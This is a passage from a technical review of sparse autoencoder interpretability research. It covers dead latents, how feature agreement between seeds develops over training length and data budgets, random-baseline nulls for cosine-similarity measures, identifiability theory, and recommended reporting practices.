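The new method had far fewer dead latents but much worse reconstruction. The comparison also left out the auxiliary loss that researchers normally use with TopK, so it doesn't show that the new method beats standard practice. On the much smaller Pythia 70M, TopK had fewer dead latents than the new method at an L0 of about 16 (2.3% against 6.6%) but more at 32.

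It's also unclear which part of the remedy helps. Chaudhry and colleagues say the L1 weights penalize the most active latents more, but their formula penalizes them less. With their settings, a latent whose average activation is a hundredth of the reference level gets ten times the reference penalty. That should make rare latents more likely to die, so the penalty on squared activations more plausibly explains the improvement. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that some latents remain inactive because 400 million tokens is too little data for such a large dictionary.

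The training of the studied network also matters. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* examines 64 small vision models trained to recognize traffic signs. The models' own weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training, had the strongest influence on their SAEs. Below a threshold near 0.01, the SAEs reused the same small set of latents, while above it they used a more diverse set. A researcher who sees many dead latents might therefore look for a fault in the SAE when the cause is in the network.

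### How to interpret a dead count

When many latents are dead, the dictionary is effectively smaller than its nominal size. With 88% dead, an SAE with 131,072 latents has only about 16,000 in use. This weakens any claim that a network lacks a concept because no latent matches it. It weakens a claim about a particular live latent less, because the researcher can test that latent directly. Some dead latents are harmless, like the four spare ones in the tied toy SAE.

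A low count of dead latents is weak evidence that the live ones are any good. The OthelloGPT SAE that found only 9 of 180 board features had 0.2% dead latents. Simon and colleagues saw the same problem on ESM3 when they normalized each activation vector instead of correcting the bias. Dead latents fell from about 75% to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than the untreated one.

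A histogram of how often each latent activates is more informative than a single count of dead latents, because it can show a separate cluster of latents that activate very rarely, whether that cluster falls above or below the cutoff for calling a latent dead. Researchers who report a count should give the window, the cutoff and the data they used. Before crediting a repair with better latents, they should also run otherwise identical code without it and check that the code marks only the intended latents as dead.

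## Training length: reconstruction settles before the features do

The directions that an SAE's latents settle on depend partly on how long training runs, and they can take far longer to settle than reconstruction does. In one experiment, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

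### Mean maximum cosine similarity and its random null

Studies of training length often measure agreement by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which applies the best-match rule to every latent and averages the results. For dictionaries A and B with F latents each,

MMCS(A, B) = (1/F) × Σ_i max_j cos(a_i, b_j)

Papers differ in how they compute and name the measure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses absolute cosines and averages the A-to-B and B-to-A comparisons. Brzozowski and Chung expand the abbreviation as "mean min cosine similarity", but their measure is the same.

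A rough formula for the random null takes four steps:

1. The inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For large d, its distribution is close to normal.
2. The chance that one such inner product exceeds t therefore falls off roughly as e^(−dt²/2).
3. Each latent in A has F candidates in B, so about F × e^(−dt²/2) of them exceed t.
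4. The largest should lie near the t at which this number equals 1, which is t ≈ √(2 ln F / d).

For 1,024 latents in 128 dimensions, ln F is 6.93 and the formula gives √(13.86/128), or 0.33. This is too high because step 2 leaves out a factor that makes large values rarer. A more exact calculation gives 0.28, or 0.30 with absolute cosines, which give each latent twice as many chances of a close match. The formula is good enough for a quick check, but published results should use an exact or simulated null.

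The null depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of latents. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so even with 65,536 latents the formula gives a null of only 0.10. An MMCS of 0.3 would be well above random for Gemma-2-2B but no better than random in the 128-dimensional case.

Each measure also needs its own null. One-to-one matching gives random dictionaries a lower score than best match does, because each latent can be matched only once. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, computes its one-to-one score for two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size as the trained ones. This approach works for any measure and doesn't require a formula for the null.

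An average can hide two different groups of latents. An early post, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, discusses a small language model in which the latents' best-match cosines with a larger dictionary peaked near 0.3 and near 1. An MMCS of 0.65 could therefore mean that half the latents match almost perfectly and the other half no better than random. The post speculates that the lower group consists of dead latents or noise.

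### Agreement that kept rising

Bright Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs with different seeds on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss leveled off by epoch 20, when the decoder directions of different runs still agreed no better than random ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at 0.73. This is 2.44 times the agreement expected between random directions (the null), which implies a null of about 0.30. Liu derived the null from the distribution of the largest of many inner products, and the predictions were within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

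Stopping training early can reverse the conclusion. *HUSAI*, a code repository, reports as its key finding that trained SAE features are "indistinguishable from random baseline", with a matching score of 0.309 against 0.300 for untrained SAEs. The random score is the same as in Liu's experiment, so the repository may describe a similar network at an earlier stage of training. In a dictionary of about 1,000 latents, the average score has a random error of only about 0.001, so the gap of 0.009 could be statistically real, but it is far too small for individual latents to count as reproducible.

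One reason for the delay may be that many inputs don't reveal a wrong direction. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the input (3, 1) contains both. Two dictionaries can rebuild it:

- The correct directions give 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1).
- The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give 2.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1).

Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents, so training a TopK SAE on this input does not favor the correct dictionary. An input that contains only the second feature would distinguish the two, because the wrong dictionary would need a negative activation to reconstruct (0, 1). If such inputs are rare, training corrects the direction slowly, much as it separates rare features slowly in the toy network.

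Liu also tested three Pythia language models, with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. On layer 21 of the largest, the SAEs had between 1.3 and 10 times as many latents as the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially. With enough training, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level at every ratio. The earlier apparent need to keep the ratio below a threshold came from stopping training too soon.

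These multiples are higher on Pythia than on the arithmetic network because Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions give it a much lower null, not because agreement was better. For a dictionary of 4,096 latents, the null would be about 0.12, which puts the Pythia scores at a little over 0.5, compared with 0.73 on the arithmetic network. A perfect score would be more than eight times random on Pythia but only 3.3 times random on the arithmetic network. Papers should therefore report the score and the null as well as any ratio between them.

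Paulo and Belrose saw the same upward trend with much more data. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M for 8 billion tokens, and the average cosine similarity between seeds rose with longer training. The curve was similar under best-match and one-to-one matching. Agreement can also level off well below 1, as it did at 0.73, after which more training does little to reduce the remaining differences between seeds.

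Liu's epochs don't convert easily into a number of tokens. Modular arithmetic tasks usually take two numbers, and modulo 113 there are only 12,769 pairs, so 1,000 epochs would repeat each one 1,000 times. Many language-model SAEs train on each activation only once. The arithmetic result is evidence that more updates raise agreement even without new data, but researchers can't use it to determine how long to train an SAE on a language model.

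### False agreement after resampling

A rise in agreement can also be misleading. When Liu resampled dead latents, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, higher than runs without resampling ever reached, and then fell below their level. Liu calls the temporary rise "phantom consistency" and attributes it to the training dynamics, not to anything the SAEs had learned.

Anthropic's resampling procedure, which points dead latents at badly reconstructed inputs, could explain this. Two SAEs trained on the same small set of inputs are likely to reconstruct the same ones badly, so resampling would copy the same vectors into both dictionaries. If 80% of the latents in each dictionary were fresh copies from one shared pool, and the rest were random, MMCS would be about 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Using the best match inflates the score further, because many latents can match a single copy in the other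 dictionary. As training continues, the copied directions move apart.

The usual random null would not catch this, because it compares the dictionaries with random directions, not copied inputs. A better control is to fill two dictionaries with vectors drawn from the training inputs by the same resampling rule and measure their MMCS before any further training. Researchers can also mark each resampling step on the agreement curve and wait for the curve to settle after the last one.

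### Decoder directions and activations

A related study, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same delay in short runs on stored activations. Reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the null. Longer training raised the similarity, but measures of whether the latents activated on the same inputs and had the same effects improved more slowly. (The study also appears as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, with an identical abstract, so the two titles are not independent evidence.)

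This second delay matters for anyone who uses latents as detectors, because two latents whose decoders agree may still detect different things. *PhysSAE* therefore also reports the correlation between the activations of the best-matched latents from different seeds.

The null-calibrated study also treats pairwise comparisons between seeds as dependent. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them. One unusual run can lower four of the ten scores, so an error bar calculated as if the ten scores were independent will be too narrow.

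### From 5 million to 500 million tokens

Liu's arithmetic experiment varied the number of passes through the data, while Ghosh and colleagues (October 2026) set out to vary the amount of data. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. JumpReLU SAEs set activations below a learned threshold to zero, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

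The experimenters ran the language model on web text and stored its activations in a buffer. At each refill, they kept a random 1%, 5%, 10% or 100% of the activations, for totals of 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. They compared the ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries trained on the smaller totals with the dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, counting shared latents by Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, which has a cutoff of 0.7.

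| Share of latents that met the strict criterion | 5M | 25M | 50M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The share rose with every increase in data and was still rising at 50 million tokens. ReLU SAEs started much higher, but BatchTopK SAEs gained more.

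The dictionaries were still related at 5 million tokens, despite the low shares. For the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same counterpart for 66.6% of latents, and matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.454, far above the null of about 0.1. Most latents had a recognizable counterpart, but it pointed only roughly the same way.

The cutoff greatly affects how many latents count as shared. On Qwen3-8B, the 50-million-token BatchTopK SAE shared 18.2% of its latents with the reference at a cutoff of 0.7, 49.5% at 0.5 and 72.8% at 0.3. The 0.7 cutoff comes from a comparison of SAEs for Pythia-160M by the research group EleutherAI, which chose it because it excluded over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed.

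The two latents in a matched pair with a low cosine can also have quite different meanings. In one example from the ReLU SAEs on Gemma, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the small run responded to medical words and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both latents responded to comparatives such as those followed by "than". These examples support a strict cutoff when interpreting individual latents, but they are too few to establish where it should be.

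### Scores that barely moved

Many benchmark scores changed much less than the dictionaries did. These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents and k = 80:

| | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Accuracy of classifiers that use one latent | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
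| Removal of misleading cues | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |

Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. A score of 0 matches the result of deleting the activations, and a score of 1 matches the result of leaving them unchanged. The other scores show no steady trend. The choice of benchmark may partly explain this, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the benchmark's scores are poor at distinguishing different points in a training run.

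The rise in loss recovered was small in percentage points, but it reduced the part that the SAE failed to recover by more than a third, from 2.1% to 1.3%. Across the 12 ReLU configurations on Gemma, the difference from the 500-million-token reference was statistically significant at all three smaller budgets. So reconstruction had nearly settled at 50 million tokens but was still improving.

On Gemma, feature absorption was worse in the ReLU SAEs trained on more data. It was about 10 percentage points higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, and this difference was also significant. This fits the earlier argument that absorption lowers the training loss, so longer training would increase it. The ReLU dictionaries therefore moved closer to a reference with a worse absorption score, which shows that better agreement with a well-trained SAE does not necessarily mean better agreement with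 the language model's own features.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations for diversity instead of at random. Their method, farthest-point sampling, repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. It produced higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons but worse reconstruction. On Gemma, the activation vectors it chose for the 5-million-token budget were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream.

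Sparsity may explain part of the gain in interpretability. In the configuration above, farthest-point sampling reduced L0 from 79.8 to 50.9 at 5 million tokens. Among the ReLU SAEs trained on the full data, interpretability scores rose as L0 fell, from 0.712 at an L0 of about 1,290 to 0.849 at an L0 of 84. A fair test of the sampling method would compare SAEs with the same L0.

### Whether less data also meant fewer updates

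Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed across budgets, used each selected activation once, and used a batch size of 2,048. These can't all be true, because at that batch size 500 million activations fill about 244,000 batches, while 5 million fill only about 2,440. This leaves an important ambiguity about how the training was run.

| How the 5-million-token run could have worked | Updates | What the rising agreement would reflect |
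| --- | --- | --- |
| Batches of 2,048, each activation used once | 2,440 | More data and more updates together |
| Batches of about 20, each activation used once | 244,000 | More data and less noisy updates |
| Batches of 2,048, each activation used about 100 times | 244,000 | More data alone |

In the first case, the result could be another instance of Liu's finding. If so, a researcher with only 5 million activations might improve agreement by training on them repeatedly. In the middle case, it would remain unclear whether larger batches could have raised agreement without new data. In the last case, repetition wouldn't help, because the small run would already have had as many updates as the reference, and only new activations could close the gap.

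The published sparsity levels rule out the simplest version of the first case. The ReLU SAEs had a 5,000-step warm-up, during which the sparsity penalty rose to full strength. If the 5-million-token run had stopped 2,440 steps into this warm-up, the penalty would have reached only about half strength. Halving the penalty weight from 0.060 to 0.030 raised the reference SAE's L0 from 84 to 271, so the 5-million-token run should have ended with an L0 of around 271 or more, but it ended at 83.4. Either the run had more than 5,000 updates or the experimenters shortened the warm-up, and the results don't show which.

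Two more runs would distinguish between the explanations. The first would train on the same 5 million activations for 244,000 updates at the normal batch size. The second would use fresh activations throughout but stop after 2,440 updates, with the schedules shortened to fit. If the first run matched the reference well, the number of updates would be the main limit.

The small training budgets also benefited from the sampling method. The 5 million activations came from all parts of a 500-million-token stream, so they covered far more documents than 5 million consecutive tokens would. The language model still had to process the whole stream. Running it on only 5 million tokens would save money, but the data would be less varied and the results might be worse.

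### Shared starting weights

The small runs probably started from the same weights as the reference. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents from the ReLU SAEs on Gemma, and in two of them the latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). The order of latents is arbitrary, so independent runs should almost never produce this. With 16,384 latents, the chance of at least two such matches in three pairs is about 1 in 90 million, and lower for a wider dictionary. Shared starting weights would easily explain the matches. The 2782 pair is especially suggestive because its indices matched even though its average cosine was below 0.2.

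Shared starting weights can make two runs agree even when training did not produce the agreement. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, and these SAEs were still competitive with fully trained ones on four quality measures. If two runs start from the same direction and each ends at a cosine of 0.8 with it, with unrelated changes, the cosine between their final directions would be about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This is higher than the 0.454 average Ghosh and colleagues found for the BatchTopK SAE at 5 million tokens. Shared starting weights could also make the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same counterpart, if each latent's encoder and decoder directions both stayed partly aligned with their starting directions.

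The rise from 2.2% to 28.9% is harder to explain by shared starting weights. The reference dictionary is fixed, and runs tend to drift from their starting weights as they train, so the starting weights alone should make agreement fall. The increase probably reflects learning. But if the small runs also saw text in the same order as the reference, they may have followed nearly the same path and stopped earlier. The percentages would then measure how far along that path they got, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

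*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* describes a useful control for a similar problem. Researchers who follow a language model through fine-tuning often start each new SAE from the previous one. The control is to retrain the first SAE with the same recipe on the unchanged model, so any movement in its directions must come from retraining. The equivalent for the data experiment would be to repeat the 500-million-token run twice, once from the same starting weights with new data and once from new starting weights.

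The repeated runs would also show how much overlap is achievable. If two full-length runs with different seeds shared only 35% of their latents, the 28.9% at 50 million tokens would be close to the best possible result. If they shared 80%, the smaller budget would be clearly inadequate. Without this comparison, the results show that more data brings a dictionary closer to one reference, but not how much data is enough.

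### What the theorem requires

More data directly helps with only one of the four conditions in the theorem by Ghosh and colleagues, that the loss on each sample approaches the true average loss. It doesn't guarantee that training comes close to the best solution, because a run can stop too early on a dataset of any size. It also can't make an objective identifiable if quite different dictionaries do equally well. The fourth condition is a shared objective, which includes the mix of data. Random sampling preserves that mix but farthest-point sampling doesn't, so the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement with farthest-point sampling, even with unlimited data.

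Dead latents violate the strict identifiability condition. A latent that never activates can point in any direction without changing the loss, so if a best solution has even one dead latent, many solutions with different directions are equally good. The theorem could still apply to the live latents, but only if they are treated separately.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't determine whether 5 million or 5 billion tokens are enough. It does explain why close counterparts may appear late. According to a corollary, the encoder and decoder matchings can agree on a counterpart while the cosines remain moderate, as happened for most BatchTopK latents at 5 million tokens.

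### Curves to report

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They found a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. A single figure at the end of training can't show whether agreement was still rising, so a report on an SAE should include several curves:

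- Reconstruction, L0 and the share of dead latents, plotted against the number of updates. The report should also give the number of distinct activations, the batch size and how often training reused each activation.
- Agreement between at least three runs with different starting weights and data orders, with the random null for the same measure on the same plot. A logarithmic time axis makes it easier to see changes that take 50 times as long as reconstruction.
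- The distribution of best-match cosines at several points in training, with dead latents shown separately, because the average can't distinguish a general improvement from a growing group of near-perfect matches.
- Agreement between the activations of matched latents on text that neither SAE saw in training.
- The average cosine between each latent and its own starting direction, which shows how much of the dictionary training has actually changed.

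The agreement curve should also mark any resampling steps. The curve can be flat early in training as well as late. In Liu's runs, agreement was still at the random level when reconstruction settled. A plateau is evidence of convergence only if it is well above the random level and persists when training runs several times as long.

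## Random seeds: the same data yields different dictionaries

Longer training makes SAEs with different seeds more alike, but their agreement levels off before it is complete, and the remaining differences can be large. Researchers disagree about whether better methods could remove these differences or whether a network's activations have no single correct decomposition.

### How many latents recur

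Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. This count uses their strict rule, which applies a cutoff of 0.7 to both the encoder and decoder directions. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared.

Adding more seeds increased the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. So some latents are much more reproducible than others.

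Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different starting weights on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They then chose one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. A latent reappears in another SAE if some decoder direction there has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. Its estimated reappearance probability is

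p̂ = (number of other SAEs in which it reappears) / N

where N is 95. A latent that reappears in 57 of them has a p̂ of 0.6. The mean was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, about 52% of the latents in this kind of SAE were stable and 10% were unstable.

The mean p̂ equals the average share of the anchor's latents that have a match in another run, so it measures the same kind of thing as the 30%. But the two studies differed in almost every other respect:

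| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Feedforward layer | Residual stream (the running total that layers add to) |
| Latents | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Matching | One-to-one | Best match |
| Average share matched | 30% | About 75% |

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger models and larger dictionaries. Requiring the encoder directions to match as well can only lower the number of matches. Both groups found that using one-to-one or best-match pairing makes almost no difference.

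For SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose reported that 42% of latents matched. At the same size, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 53% to 57% were stable, depending on the layer. Their average share matched must therefore have been at least 50%, even though their SAEs had about an eighth as much training data. The looser matching rule probably explains much of this gap, although the two groups also used different activations.

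Increasing dictionary size doesn't always have the same effect on stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased it from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### The effect of the sparsity method

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs agreed less across seeds than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same difference on GPT-2:

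| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK, trained to work at several values of k | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable, but it left 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. JumpReLU reconstructed almost as well as TopK and had about a third as many unstable latents.

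A larger k also reduces agreement between TopK SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with three different seeds. At k = 64, 64% of latents had a match in both of the other runs, but at k = 256 only 3% did. Many latents in the k = 256 SAEs were dead or very rarely active, but even among the live ones only about 16% had a match in both.

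### What unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by masking (ablating) them. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers masked four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Masking unstable latents still changed the explained variance only slightly and made GPT-2's predictions only modestly worse, while masking far fewer stable latents did much more damage.

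Stable and unstable latents also seemed to detect different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones.

Some seed-specific latents are still easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose describe one that activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its counterpart in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 and seemed unrelated. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might have missed this concept.

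Unstable latents can also look very important. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much ablating each one worsened the language model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2, two seeds shared 5% to 11% of the top 50 latents, compared with 47% to 63% of all live latents. In two Gemma models, the top 50 were more reproducible than the rest.

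The cause was a single direction that contained most of the variance in the activations, 97% of it in GPT-2. Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and the input is (6, 0). An SAE can rebuild the input in several ways:

- One latent with the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 6.
- Two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 5.
- Two latents with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 3.75.

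All three are exact, so the training loss of a TopK SAE with k of at least 2 doesn't favor any of them, and each seed can produce a different set. In the middle case, ablating one of the two latents leaves (3, −4). This halves the original signal and adds a large perpendicular error, because the latents' perpendicular parts no longer cancel. Delisle and Tan found that removing only the perpendicular part caused 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested. These latents ranked highly because ablating them broke the cancellation, not because each one carried an important concept.

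An L1 penalty favors the single latent, whose activation is 6, over the pairs, whose activations add up to 10 and 7.5. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the shared part of the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But the share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dominant direction explains only a small part of seed dependence.

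This result limits the masking result but does not contradict it. The latents that rebuild the dominant direction made up only about 1% of live latents, so random samples of unstable latents would contain few of them. Gerasimov and colleagues also rescaled the activations before training, which may have weakened the effect. Researchers who select latents by ablation effect, as some do when tracing circuits, are most likely to encounter the problem.

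### A plane that two runs describe by different axes

The same ambiguity can affect a larger region of the activation space. Suppose a network uses a plane in which activations point in all directions equally often. Two TopK SAEs with k = 2 each assign three latents to it:

- Run A learns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).
- Run B learns (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87).

Run A can rebuild the input (1, 0.87) as 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87), and run B can rebuild it as 1.5 × (0.5, 0.87) + 0.5 × (0.5, −0.87). With the best activations, either dictionary can rebuild every point in the plane from two latents. A real encoder would make some errors, but by symmetry they would be equally large for both runs. Yet the two dictionaries have no directions in common, and the best match in B for any direction in A has a cosine of only 0.5.

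Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always found the 80 features outside the plane. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the region they spanned was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

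The unstable latents of GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents described a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognize unstable decoder directions in one run worked nearly as well on other runs.

But the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable directions had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A random direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. So the region the runs share narrows down an individual latent far less than a plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues say their synthetic model demonstrates a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that this mechanism produces every unstable latent.

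### Identifiability and why longer training can't supply it

The plane example is not identifiable because its training objective has more than one best solution, even ignoring the order of the latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives a testable version of the definition, which requires independent runs on unlimited data to produce nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from order and sign.

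Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, distinguish between recovering the true variables only up to a linear mixture and recovering each one individually, up to order and scale. The two runs in the plane reach only the first, weaker level. In experiments, small neural networks with just enough neurons always reached the weaker level. Individual neurons matched individual variables only when the variables were sparse and non-negative and the network's activations were also non-negative, because these constraints ruled out the mixtures.

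For sparse dictionaries, the usual condition involves the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the standard result that if the spark is greater than 2k, no input has two different exact codes with k active latents. Each dictionary in the plane example has a spark of 3, because any three directions in a plane are dependent. The guarantee therefore covers k = 1 but not k = 2.

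Song and colleagues apply a theorem that extends this from the codes to the dictionary itself. If two dictionaries meet the spark condition and perfectly rebuild a suitable set of inputs with k-sparse codes, they must be identical up to order and scale. For F latents, the set in the theorem contains

k × (number of ways to choose k latents from F)²

inputs. For 16 latents and k = 3, this is 3 × 560², or 940,800. Song and colleagues came close to full recovery in that setting with 50,000 samples, so the theorem asks for more than training needs in practice. But for 16,384 latents and k = 64, the number is about 10^363, and real SAEs also have reconstruction errors. The theorem therefore shows that overcomplete dictionaries can have a unique answer, but not that any SAE on a language model does. Song and colleagues likewise treat agreement on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency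 and not as proof of identifiability.

Longer training can't fix a lack of identifiability. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, so when two dictionaries have the same loss, further training doesn't select between them. More data of the same kind doesn't help either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early in training and then leveled off near 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly.

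A plateau can also occur because the loss has many local optima where training can stop, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain seed dependence. If the final losses clearly differ, a researcher can keep the run with the lowest loss, but choosing between dictionaries with practically equal losses requires an added constraint or different data.

Even a fully reproducible dictionary doesn't guarantee reproducible activations. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different latents on the same input.

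### The case for reporting consistency

Song and colleagues want researchers to report a consistency score for every new SAE design. Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average absolute cosine between two runs' decoder directions under the best one-to-one matching. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs. They found that two or three runs were enough for a stable estimate.

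The first test used 16 synthetic features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs reached a score of 0.97 against the true features, and standard ReLU SAEs reached 0.63. PW-MCC, which doesn't use the true features, followed nearly the same curve during training for both types. The test favored TopK because the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct k. The standard SAEs peaked at 0.72 and got worse with further training.

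Their score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs came from Pythia-160M, and they offer it as proof that high consistency is achievable. Matched latents agreed much more closely when they were active more often, with an average cosine of 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most frequent one. Latents with similar directions also had similar explanations. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model rated the explanations' similarity at 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and at 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

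TopK SAEs also scored higher than standard ReLU SAEs here. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One reason may be that PW-MCC averages over all latents, and the standard SAEs had many rarely active ones with low scores. Another may be that Song and colleagues chose the settings with the highest PW-MCC for each type, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs of similar sparsity. The ranking seems to depend on these choices, so neither result shows which type is more consistent in general.

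PW-MCC ignores signs. In the plane example, each direction in A is the exact opposite of one in B, so PW-MCC would be 1 even though the two dictionaries' latents respond to different inputs.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes that researchers report how many matched feature pairs pass a test of their effect on the network's output, in addition to how many have high cosine similarity. On the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

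Paulo and Belrose conclude instead from seed dependence that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses. On this view, a latent that appears in only one run can still be worth studying if experiments on the network confirm what it does, but a concept's absence from one dictionary is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

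The two positions overlap. Song and colleagues accept that for a single study with a fixed SAE design, longer training may be a better use of computing power than a second seed, provided the researchers mention the omission as a limitation. They also warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still lead to plausible explanations that don't reflect what the network does. A preference for consistent latents may also lead researchers to neglect rare concepts, such as those for less common languages. The main disagreement is about how much of the remaining inconsistency better training could remove. The 0.80 comes from a small network and settings chosen for consistency, while the 30% comes from a much larger network and dictionary, so the two results don't settle that question.

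Any such measurement also needs independent runs. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had used these SAEs to match latents between adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think that group's positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

### Methods built for consistency

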